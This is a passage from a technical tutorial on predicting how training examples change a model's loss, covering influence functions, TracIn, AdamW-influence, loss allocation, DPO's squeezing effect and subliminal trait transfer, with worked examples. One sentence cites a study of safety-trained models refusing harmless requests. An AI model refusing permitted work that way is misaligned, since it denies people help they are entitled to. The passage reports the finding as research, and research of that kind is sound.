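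A low divergence is easier to achieve if training hardly changed the model, because predicting no change would then also give a low divergence. With only two supervised models in the comparison, the difference may also come more from how far each run moved the weights than from the type of training. Longer runs do seem to leave the linear region, since the linear approximation began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps.

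A model can also be trained to stay close to its linear approximation. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights while fine-tuning RoBERTa with LoRA. The table gives their results for sentiment classification, with divergence measured between the fine-tuned model and a linearized version of it.

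| Strength of penalty | Distance moved | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

The strongest penalty cut the distance by almost 90% but the divergence by only about 40%, and it reduced accuracy somewhat. A short distance helps but does not guarantee that a prediction made at the start will be accurate. Any forecast of which inputs a run will harm has this problem, because the later gradients are not available before the run.

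### What happened and what would have happened

Adding up one-step predictions estimates the *realized* effect of an example, which is the total change in the probe's loss over the steps that used the example. The *counterfactual* effect is how much the probe's final loss would have differed if the model had trained without the example. The two can differ greatly when examples are redundant.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. Two identical training examples, A and B, and the probe all have the loss ½(1 − θ)². At a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the distance between θ and 1. A step on A moves θ to 0.5, and a step on B then moves it to 0.75. The probe's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.031.

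| Example | Fall in the probe's loss at its step | Rise in final loss if left out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| B | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Both | 0.469 | 0.469 |

A's realized effect is four times B's only because A came first. If training had skipped A, B would have lowered the loss by as much as A did, so the two counterfactual effects are equal. They are also small, and together they account for well under half of the total reduction in loss. Over five passes through the pair, the realized effects grow to 0.40 and 0.10, but leaving either example out of all five passes raises the final loss by less than 0.0005.

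For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues regard leave-one-out effects as the inferior measure when a data set contains copies or near copies, but which measure is better depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether deleting A alone would matter needs the counterfactual effect, which is very small. The realized effect is better for finding out which examples the model learned something from, though it gives higher scores to examples that appear early. Neither score for a single example gives the effect of deleting every copy, which requires treating the copies as a group.

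An example can also have a large counterfactual effect but no realized effect. Suppose the model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0, and the probe's loss is ½(1 − ab)². Example X has the loss ½(1 − a)², and example Y has the same loss as the probe. At a learning rate of 0.5, a step on X raises a to 0.5. The product ab is still 0, so the probe's loss stays at 0.5. A step on Y then raises b to 0.25 and lowers the probe's loss to 0.383. Without the step on X, the gradient of Y would have been zero and the probe's loss would have stayed at 0.5. X therefore has a realized effect of zero and a counterfactual effect of 0.117, which is the entire improvement.

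### Unrolling later steps

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines the SGD-influence of a training example as the difference between the parameters of two runs. The second, counterfactual run starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches in the same order, but omits the example's gradient wherever it would have appeared. The sum of the remaining gradients in each batch is still divided by the original batch size, so the other examples keep their weights.

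Running training again for every example takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result. If training omits example z from step s alone, the estimated rise in the probe's final loss is

(η_s/b) ∇L_probe(θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L_z(θ_s)

This expression is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L_z(θ_s), multiplied by η_s/b, is the missing part of the step, so it equals the displacement δ between the two runs immediately afterwards. Each bracket updates the displacement for one later step, where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. At the displaced parameters, the batch gradient differs by about H_tδ, so δ becomes about δ − η_tH_tδ after the step. The dot product of the final displacement with the probe's gradient at the end of the run estimates the change in the probe's loss. Summing this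 expression over all the steps that used z estimates the effect of leaving z out of the whole run.

In a direction with curvature λ, each bracket multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ. Positive curvature below 2/η, the edge-of-stability threshold, shrinks the displacement because later steps make up for the missing one. Negative curvature, or curvature above the threshold, makes it grow.

In the example with A and B, omitting A leaves θ lower by 0.5 after the first step. The loss on B has curvature 1, so the bracket is 1 − 0.5 and the displacement shrinks to 0.25, which matches the true displacement. The probe's gradient at the end has size 0.25, giving an estimated rise of 0.0625. The actual rise is 0.094 because the probe's loss curves over the displacement. SGD-influence also gives 0.0625 for B, so it correctly treats the copies as equal, whereas TracIn scores them 0.5 and 0.125. TracIn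 gives example X a score of zero, while SGD-influence gives it 0.219, which is nearly twice the true counterfactual effect but has the right sign.

### The additive assumption and diverging runs

TracIn's score is a plain sum over steps, so a change to one step contributes one term and leaves every later step as it was. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a hidden assumption when people use TracIn to predict retraining. In real training, the later steps would start from different parameters and have different gradients. The paper differentiates the whole run with respect to an example's weight and gets TracIn's sum plus another first-order term, −Σ η_tH_tδ_t, where δ_t is the displacement built up by step t.

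This objection applies only to the counterfactual use of TracIn. The sum needs no such term to account for the change in loss that did occur, because the later steps happened as recorded.

Predictions over long training runs can still be unreliable when they include the missing term. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between the altered and unaltered runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They also gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image classifier, with the same batches and random numbers as in the unaltered run. The distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. The linear estimate relies on a derivative, which describes the effect of an infinitely small change in an example's weight. It may no longer be accurate once training has amplified the effect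 of a real change this much.

One experiment tested how long predictions last by reducing the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and comparing influence scores from the starting checkpoint with the changes in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell to around zero and stayed there. For ResNet, it was never high and declined steadily. Adjusting the gradients for Adam's scaling made the BERT predictions worse, contrary to what the one-step results would suggest. The adjusted scores still ignored later steps, so this is a poor test of a full correction for Adam.

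Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores should be used to predict the effect of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps. They used the scores this way to correct wrong predictions. For each one, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the right answer for the test input, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked much better than using random examples, but for ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2%.

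### Influence functions and the final model

Influence functions are an older way of estimating leave-one-out effects that needs only the trained model and its data. The usual formula for the rise in the probe's loss after leaving out one of n training examples is

(1/n) ∇L_probe · H⁻¹ ∇L_z

where H is the curvature of the average training loss. The inverse comes from unrolling an endless run. Suppose full-batch gradient descent has settled at a minimum with constant curvature, and z goes missing from every step. The displacements left by the missing pieces add up to (η/n)[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …]∇L_z. This is a geometric series with the sum (1/n)H⁻¹∇L_z, provided that the curvature is positive and the learning rate is low enough.

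Neural network training rarely stops at such a minimum, so programs add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H to make the inverse stable. In the ResNet experiments by Schioppa and colleagues, the most negative curvature was about −5 and the regularization about 0.0001, which is far too little to make the curvature positive in every direction. They also prove that the formula doesn't need a convex loss. If H is invertible, the altered loss has zero gradient at some nearby point, but retraining isn't guaranteed to end there.

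People who download a published model usually have neither its checkpoints nor its training algorithm. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that without these, it is impossible to recover what an example contributed during training, but possible to measure how sensitive the finished model is to it. They train the model further, with and without the example, and average the difference in loss over 100 random orderings of the data. Averaging reduces the noise of a single run, and 10 or 20 orderings gave most of the benefit.

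They compared these differences with gradient-based scores on four tabular data sets, one image data set and one data set of film-review sentences. After a little further training, the plain gradient-gradient product was among the best methods and usually better than the cosine. Its agreement with the real effects then fell with more training, at a rate that depended on the data set. Agreement for several influence-function methods stayed steadier or even improved, but never reached the gradient product's peak.

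This fits the derivation. Very heavy damping outweighs the curvature, so the influence formula becomes proportional to the gradient-gradient product, which describes the first small step. With less damping, the formula predicts further into training but depends on a rough estimate of the curvature. Agreement was much lower for every method on the image classifier and the BERT sentence classifier, and Wei and colleagues suggest that agreement this low may not count as a real approximation. The encouraging early results come mostly from small networks trained on tabular data.

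### Measuring the error under AdamW

Deng, Hu and colleagues (May 2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, made the most detailed study of where unrolled estimates go wrong. Their reference is the exact effect of removing one example from one update and then replaying the rest of the run. They sort the errors by origin:

- *Config-level* errors occur when the formula does not match the training procedure, such as its optimizer, batches, data order or learning-rate schedule.
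- *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations such as the first-order expansion.
- *System-level* errors come from rounding and from GPU operations that vary between runs. They affect the retrained reference as well as the estimate.

Replaying the training log accounts for the batches, data order and learning rates, but the optimizer is harder to account for. Deng and colleagues' correction, AdamW-influence, tracks how leaving out an example shifts the parameters and both of Adam's running averages, m and v. At each later step, the parameter shift δ_t changes the gradient by H_tδ_t. This change enters both averages, which then alter the next few steps. AdamW-influence takes about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence.

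They scored each method's ranking of training examples by its rank correlation with the exact effects. The models were a small fully connected network and a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, GPT-2 trained further on WikiText-2, and Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions. All four were trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
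| Fully connected network | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

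AdamW-influence does better in every row, but the relative gains can mislead. The largest gain is sixfold, from 0.015 to 0.090, but neither ranking is useful. The gains for GPT-2 matter more because they turn a weak ranking into a fairly good one.

When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks with SGD instead, the order reversed. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence 0.047. Matching the formula to the optimizer helps, but AdamW-influence has no general advantage.

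Even with the right optimizer, the correlation falls as the learning rate rises, because larger steps push the real and counterfactual runs further apart and the linear formula leaves out more at each step. In the fully connected network, most of the remaining error came from errors in predicting how far the final parameters would move, and little came from converting that movement into a change in loss.

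The errors also build up over the steps that remain after the example's removal. On the MNIST networks, AdamW-influence ranked the effects of examples used in the same batch near the end of training almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested, but it ranked examples used earlier less accurately. The GPT-2 results also show the combined effect of learning rate and number of steps. Doubling the number of training texts, which lengthened the run from 48 to 96 steps, cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001. At 0.00001, the correlation fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

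All the runs in this comparison had fewer than 100 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning often takes thousands, so even the better correlations in the table are weak evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for an example used early in a long run.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate which examples have large errors without retraining. For parameter i at step t, the error that the linear formula adds is roughly proportional to

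η_t ( ‖δ_t‖² / √v̂_{t,i} + [H_tδ_t]ᵢ² / v̂_{t,i} )

where δ_t is the displacement that AdamW-influence has estimated. The first term reflects changes in the curvature itself and arises under any optimizer. The second comes from Adam's division by √v̂. Both grow with the square of the displacement, so examples that knock the run further off course get less reliable scores. Adding up these errors over the remaining steps gives a proxy for the error in the final parameters.

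On the MNIST networks, the proxy had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error, across 4,992 training examples per test. Computing it takes one extra product of the curvature matrix and a vector at each step. Researchers could use it to set aside the least reliable scores, but it doesn't give the direction of the error, and Deng and colleagues did not validate it on the language models.

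### How often to recompute gradients

To explain what happened during a run, gradients should be spaced according to how far the parameters move. A thousand steps at the peak learning rate usually move the parameters much farther than a thousand at the end of a decay schedule. Checkpoints chosen in advance can reasonably be spaced by the sum of the learning rates, with extra ones wherever the loss drops quickly.

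One can test the checkpoint spacing by comparing the predicted and actual changes in loss over each interval separately, because errors in different intervals can cancel in the total. If the error over an interval is too large, adding a checkpoint in the middle should roughly halve it.

Averaging the gradients at both ends of an interval, as one would for a single large step, often works better than adding checkpoints. In the ten-step example, this predicts a change of −0.4945, against an actual change of −0.4946, though a symmetry in the example makes the result unusually good. Dividing the total change among training examples is harder, because the shares depend on the path training took and the gradients along it.

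Before a run, later checkpoints don't exist, so gradients can only be computed at the starting parameters. If the model may be in the kernel regime, one can use these gradients to predict the logits, train for a short stretch, and compare the predictions with the actual logits. When the predictions start to drift, one can recompute the gradients from the current parameters and forecast only the next stretch.

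For counterfactual effects, predicting over fewer steps is a better safeguard than recomputing the gradients more often, which can't replace the missing brackets. When Deng and colleagues used AdamW-influence to choose training data for the fully connected network, they tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold therefore lengthened the best horizon only fivefold, though 25 was the longest they tried. For Llama 3.2 1B they settled on 2 steps. A different model or data set will need its own search, which can start from these numbers.

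## Splitting a predicted change into its sources

The predicted change ∇L · Δ is a sum with one term per parameter, so we can split it by layer. We can also split it by direction in parameter space or, because the update is itself built from the gradients of training examples, by training example, as TracIn does. Measuring the loss before and after a step gives a more accurate total but doesn't show how much each source contributed.

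Any error in the predicted change carries over to its parts. If the predicted fall in loss is twice the actual fall, the parts also add up to twice the actual fall, and the breakdown doesn't show which ones are too large. The parts also depend on the coordinates. In the worked example, the predicted change of −0.0940 splits evenly between the two weights. It splits unevenly if the same movement is described by how far the weights moved together, along (1, 1), and how far they moved apart, along (1, −1).

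| Coordinates | First part | Second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight, second weight | −0.0470 | −0.0470 | −0.0940 |
| Moving together, moving apart | −0.1058 | +0.0118 | −0.0940 |

Both rows are correct, even though both parts help equally in the first and one part does harm in the second. If we laid one axis along the gradient, it would account for the entire predicted change and the other axes for none of it.

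### By parameter

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, split the loss change by parameter to study how small image classifiers learn. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each parameter's movement on each step by the slope of the loss over the whole training set. They say a parameter "helped" on a step if this product is negative and "hurt" if it is positive. A parameter can hurt because the batch was unrepresentative, because momentum carried it the wrong way, or because it overshot.

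Slopes taken only at the start of each step were far too inaccurate, so Lan and colleagues used the 1 : 4 : 1 weighted average described earlier for large steps, and subdivided the step when the error was still too large. The table compares the two versions, summed over whole runs.

| Network, data and optimizer | Overstatement of the fall in loss, start of step only | Error with weighted average |
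|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 75% | 0.004% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD with momentum | 171% | 0.001% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, Adam | 924% | 0.05% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum | 1,190% | 0.03% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD without momentum | 4,250% | 0.27% |

In the last row, the first-order parts add up to more than 40 times the actual fall in loss, even though each part covers a single step and uses a fresh gradient. The remainders kept the same sign, so they accumulated. This is expected near the edge of stability, where curvature cancels most of the predicted descent.

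With the accurate version, between 50.2% and 57.8% of the parameters that had any effect lowered the loss on an average step. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the figure never exceeded 51.1%. No group of parameters lowered the loss reliably, since most lowered it on about half of the steps and raised it on the rest. In the ResNet trained with SGD, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps.

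In a space with many dimensions, the update is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient of the full training loss, so the sum consists of many positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. This helps explain why about half of the individual weights move the wrong way, which surprised Lan and colleagues. The count also depends on the choice of axes, and it doesn't mean that half of the movement is wasted.

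Summing the terms within each layer showed that the first and last layers of the ResNet trained with SGD raised the loss over the whole of training, consistently across ten runs. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values lowered the final training loss, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then reduced the loss less. The allocation describes only the training that happened, so it doesn't show what would have happened if a layer had been frozen. For the same reason, an example's realized effect can differ from its counterfactual effect.

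Lan and colleagues guessed that the last layer behaved as it did because it lagged behind the others as the weights oscillated. With momentum of 0.9, the gradients behind each step are nine steps old on average. When they reduced the momentum of the last layer alone, its contribution improved almost in proportion to the reduction in delay, while other layers' contributions worsened. This is decent evidence for the lag, though only in one network. The method needs gradients over the full training set at every step, and they tried it only on small vision tasks.

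### By direction

Individual weights are a convenient set of axes but there is little reason to think that a network learns one skill per weight. POLCA, the method that Kangaslahti and colleagues used to find hidden breakthroughs, replaces them with directions in which the loss curves sharply. It works as follows:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the average training loss curves most, ignoring directions already on the list, and add it to the list.
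2. For each example and each stretch between checkpoints, multiply the component of the example's gradient along a direction by the distance the parameters moved along it. Add a second-order correction.
3. Sum these products over the run to get one curve per example and direction. Drop directions along which the average curve rises, since they probably reflect oscillation, and then drop the examples whose own curve rises.
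4. Along each remaining direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The reasoning is that examples that improve at the same time and along the same direction probably depend on the same skill. An example can belong to several groups, since it may need several skills. The curves do not add up to an example's total predicted change, because a few dozen directions cover very little of a space with millions of dimensions.

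The main test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, but not by whether they required carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Kangaslahti and colleagues then looked for the group with the highest share of digits that needed a carry. They also counted groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning that the curve bends most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss has flattened out.

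| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| 50 largest individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Random directions | 90% | 3% |
| High-curvature directions, first-order only | 95% | 31% |
| High-curvature directions, with correction | 97% | 36% |

Most of the jump from 51% to 97% doesn't require high-curvature directions, since random directions already reach 90%. Part of the gain may come from having 50 sets of groups to search instead of one. The choice of directions matters much more for late breakthroughs, where using random directions reveals almost nothing. There is good evidence that POLCA separates skills, but how strong the evidence is that it needs high-curvature directions depends on what one wants to find.

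The experiment on ordinary language used a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of those had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as words that follow a comma. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun and the loss on similar phrases in lists changed with opposite signs.

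A description counted as simple if, at each position, one or two parts of speech covered 70% of the group. This is a loose standard, and the researchers refined the labels by hand. They consider the best choice of directions an open question. Larger models would also require a way to find the directions with less compute, and probably fewer checkpoints, which would make the timing of the breakthroughs less precise.

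### By pair of inputs

For a single SGD step on one training example, the prediction also factors into three parts with separate meanings. Let z be the network's outputs before the final conversion to probabilities (the logits), and let J be the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every parameter. The chain rule gives

∇L_probe = J_probeᵀ a,  ∇L_train = J_trainᵀ g

where a and g are the gradients of the two losses with respect to their own logits. Substituting these into the formula for one step gives

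predicted change = −η aᵀ K g,  K = J_probe J_trainᵀ

The vector g is the error signal on the training input. For cross-entropy it equals the model's probabilities minus the target, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. K is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which relates this error signal to the change in the probe's logits, and a measures how sensitive the probe's loss is to that change. In the worked example, a, K and g were −0.6225, 4 and −0.3775. If Adam's scaling factors P are held fixed, the kernel becomes J_probe P J_trainᵀ, where P replaces η. The rest is unchanged, except that Adam's stored history of past gradients also contributes.

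This factoring helps diagnose a prediction near zero. As in the logistic example, the model may already fit the training example well, or the two inputs may have little in common. The model may also already be confident and correct about the probe, which makes the probe's loss insensitive. A different training label would change the prediction much only in the first case, because the label affects g but not a or K.

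#### How similar two inputs are to a network

The kernel gives a definition of similarity that doesn't rely on human judgement. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, ask how much a parameter change designed to move the output on input x would also move the output on x′. For a network with one output f, the smallest change that raises f(x) by ε is ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². To first order, it raises f(x′) by ε times

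∇f(x′) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

In the logistic example this ratio is 4/5, so a step that raises the score of (2, 1) by 0.1 raises the score of (1, 2) by 0.08. The ratio is not symmetric in general. Dividing by both lengths instead gives the cosine, which is symmetric.

Charpiat and colleagues use gradients of the output instead of the loss because the loss depends on the labels, which may be wrong. Their interest came from a network that learned to align building maps with satellite photographs. The training maps were badly aligned, yet after three rounds of training and realigning, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. Their explanation is that a step on one image also changes the output on images that the network treats as similar, so random errors in the labels of similar images partly average out.

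The definition still depends on how the parameters are written. Suppose we store the second weight of the logistic model as 10u and train u instead. The model can represent the same functions, but the slopes with respect to u are ten times larger than those with respect to the original weight, and the cosine between the two inputs rises from 0.8 to 0.99. Gradient descent would also take different steps, so 0.99 is the correct value for the new training run. A high cosine therefore describes a network together with its parameterization and optimizer. Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients, which measure the size of a parameter change by its effect on the outputs, would remove the dependence on parameterization.

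### Why preference tuning can lower the preferred answer

The loss in DPO, the preference-training method mentioned earlier, rewards a growing gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, but researchers kept finding that both probabilities fell. The three factors help explain this result, which *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) traces to the downward push on the rejected answer.

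They follow the log probabilities of all possible answers at once, so the vector a becomes a matrix A:

Δ log π = −η A K g

The row of A for answer y is a vector with 1 at y's own logit and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of the model's probabilities. Raising an answer's logit therefore makes that answer more likely and all the others less likely, and the decrease for the others is larger when the raised answer has a higher probability.

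A step that only pushes down a rejected answer reverses the sign of the error signal, so the rejected answer's logit falls and every other logit rises in proportion to its current probability. The table shows this for four one-word answers, with a step size and kernel chosen so that each push moves only its own logit, by the full amount of the push.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Predicted change in log probability | Actual change | Probability after |
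|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the model's favourite | 90% | +0.90 | +0.10 | +0.06 | 95.8% |
| B, a good answer | 5% | +0.05 | −0.75 | −0.79 | 2.3% |
| C, another answer | 4% | +0.04 | −0.76 | −0.80 | 1.8% |
| D, the rejected answer | 1% | −0.99 | −1.79 | −1.83 | 0.2% |

B's logit rose slightly, but its probability more than halved because A's logit rose much more. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the rejected answer is already unlikely, because that answer has almost no probability left to lose but the update still pushes it down at close to full strength.

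DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. If B were the preferred answer in the table, the effects of the two pushes on A and C would cancel exactly, and B's probability would rise. In longer answers, the preferred and rejected texts provide different contexts after the first word where they differ, so the two pushes pass through different kernels and no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for a single output with only the downward push, and say the full case is more complicated.

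The kernel can also lower the preferred answer's probability without any squeezing, because if the network treats the two answers as similar, an update that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues (2025) developed a score that finds the training pairs contributing most to the fall in preferred answers' probability. Removing those pairs reduced the harm, and they recommend training on pairs whose answers differ clearly.

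Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 examples and tracked 500 of them, along with rephrased answers, answers to other questions and random text. During eight epochs of DPO, the log probability of almost every kind of answer fell, including the preferred ones. The lost probability had moved to the words the model considered most likely at each position in the preferred answer, whose total log probability rose from −113 to −63.

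The kernel's effect also showed in rephrased answers that had not appeared in training. The likelihood of rephrased rejected answers fell faster than that of rephrased preferred ones. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which only trains the model to make answers more likely, the preferred answer to one training question also kept becoming more likely as a response to other questions. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations, such as when a fact from one answer appears in another.

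These experiments ran for many epochs, far longer than a single first-order prediction can cover. To extend the argument to a full run, the paper assumes that each example's relative influence on the others stays fairly stable. The results match the predicted directions of change but do not test the predicted sizes.

Ren and Sutherland got better evidence from an intervention. If squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely answers, making the rejected answers more likely beforehand should weaken it, so they trained a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO. Other answers then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, ChatGPT and Claude both slightly favoured the standard model's responses. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the responses of the model trained on both kinds of answer 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

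Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, address the same term in models that handle images and text. They multiply the rejected answer's part of the DPO loss by a weight that approaches zero as that answer becomes unlikely under the model. On a standard image-captioning test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 142.6 with their full method and 136.9 with ordinary DPO. The full method also changes the supervised stage before DPO, but based on further tests, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the weight.

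*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) later used the same factoring to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. The analysis covered only the first token of each response, which avoids the sum over tokens that longer responses require.

### Facts and their negations

Comparing gradients can reveal unwanted couplings, such as a high cosine between the gradients of a fact and its negation. Chang and colleagues measured this cosine on 410 pairs like "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is not Paris", using the log probability of the final name as the score. The mean was about as high in Qwen3-30B (0.86) as in the smaller Qwen3-4B (0.85), and lower in OLMo-3-7B (0.62). If the two gradients are equally long, a cosine of 0.85 means that a small step along the fact's gradient raises the negation's score 85% as much as it raises the fact's.

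The three factors suggest that the gradients are similar because the two sentences share almost all their words, which should make the kernel between them large, and because both scores reward the same final name, which makes the error signals alike. Unrelated sentences ending in "Paris" might also have similar gradients. Comparing against such sentences would show how much of the 0.85 is related to negation and how much comes from training the model to say "Paris".

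Chang and colleagues also ask whether any network could keep its beliefs consistent through first-order updates alone. As explained earlier, this requires that if a statement has gradient u, its negation has gradient −u. They suppose that the gradient of "p and q" is a function F of the gradients of p and q, and argue that F should be linear in each of them. Since "p and p" means the same as p, F(u, u) = u, and likewise F(−u, −u) = −u for "not p". But because F is linear in each argument, the two minus signs cancel, so F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u. Hence u = −u, and the gradient must be zero.

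The theorem follows from its premises, but they are strong. It requires consistency under every possible small update, and linearity in both arguments is an assumption about what systematic reasoning should look like. A carefully chosen update could still change a fact and its consequences together. The theorem shows that the geometry of the gradients cannot make this happen automatically, at least for steps short enough to pass the step-size test described earlier.

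### Learning a teacher's traits from unrelated data

The same kind of algebra applies when one model imitates another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Fine-tuning a second model on the lists increased its preference for owls too, even though the lists never mentioned them. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

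The theorem explains why a shared starting point matters. The teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own training loss L_T, which changes its parameters by εd, where d = −∇L_T(θ₀). This changes the teacher's outputs on any input by about εJd.

The student now takes one step towards the teacher's outputs on that input. With a squared-error loss, its error signal is its own output minus the teacher's, or about −εJd, so gradient descent moves the student by

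Δ_student = ηεJᵀJd

The predicted change in the teacher's own loss, evaluated on the student, is therefore

∇L_T(θ₀) · Δ_student = −ηε d · JᵀJd = −ηε‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so to first order the student's step cannot raise the teacher's loss. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. It also holds when the loss is averaged over many inputs, and when cross-entropy replaces squared error, because that change only puts a matrix with no negative eigenvalues between Jᵀ and J.

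The logistic model shows why the choice of input doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher takes a step on (1, 2) with label 1 at a learning rate of 0.1, and the student then copies the teacher's score on (1, −2). The two inputs have a cosine of −0.6, so the teacher's step lowers its score on (1, −2) by 0.187. When the student copies that drop, its score on (1, 2) rises, because the similarity is negative. With a learning rate of 0.1 for the student too, the predicted change in the teacher's loss is −0.035. The similarity enters once in the effect of the teacher's step on (1, −2) and again in the effect of the student's step on (1, 2), so its sign cancels.

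Several conditions have to hold:

- **Shared parameters.** Teacher and student must start from the same values. Otherwise two different tables J appear in the product, and the result is no longer a squared length.
- **Small steps.** Both steps must be short enough for the first-order terms to dominate.
- **Plain gradient descent.** If the student uses Adam, the scaling P comes between d and JᵀJd, and the product can be negative. If the teacher uses Adam, a student trained with SGD still moves towards the teacher, but this need not lower the teacher's loss.
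- **A visible difference.** If the teacher's update doesn't change its outputs on the chosen inputs, then Jd = 0 and the student learns nothing. In the logistic model this happens with the input (2, −1).

The number-list experiments break some of these conditions because they involve many steps and text from which the researchers removed some samples. Without filtering, the expected cross-entropy gradient over samples equals the gradient for the teacher's full set of probabilities, but filtering changes that average. The theorem therefore provides a plausible mechanism and correctly shows that the shared starting point matters, but it doesn't predict how strongly a trait will carry over in a real fine-tuning run.

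## Predicting which inputs a fine-tuning run will harm

A model forgets an input when fine-tuning makes it worse on that input. Two measures of forgetting are the rise in loss and whether a correct answer becomes wrong. The answer becomes wrong when the margin, the gap in log probability between the correct answer and the strongest alternative, falls below zero. These measures can rank inputs differently. With two possible answers, a drop in the correct answer's probability from 99% to 70% raises the loss by 0.35 but leaves the model's answer unchanged, while a drop from 52% to 48% raises the loss by only 0.08 but makes the answer wrong.

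To first order, the loss on a probe will rise if ∇L · Δ is positive, and the model will stop answering correctly if the current margin plus the predicted change in the margin is negative. The update Δ is unknown before the run, so it must be estimated from the training gradients at the starting parameters. This assumes that neither the probe's gradient nor the training gradients will change much during the run.

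### Guarding one step at a time

Gradient Episodic Memory, the 2017 method by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, needs neither assumption over a whole run because it recomputes every gradient before each step. Let g be the gradient on the new example and g₁ the gradient of the average loss on the stored examples of an old task. As described earlier, the method alters any step for which g · g₁ is negative. It replaces g with the closest vector whose product with g₁ is not negative:

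g̃ = g − (g · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁

Suppose g = (3, 1) and g₁ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2 and ‖g₁‖² is 2, so g̃ = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2).

| Step | Predicted change, new example | Predicted change, old task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 × (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| −0.1 × (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |

Removing the predicted harm reduces the predicted progress on the new example by a fifth. With several old tasks, the new vector must satisfy all the constraints at once, which can prevent any learning. For example, if a second old task has the gradient (1, −2), the closest permitted vector is (0, 0). A network with a million parameters has far more possible update directions than this two-parameter example. The method finds the vector by solving a small optimization problem with one variable per old task, but it must also compute a gradient for every old task at every step.

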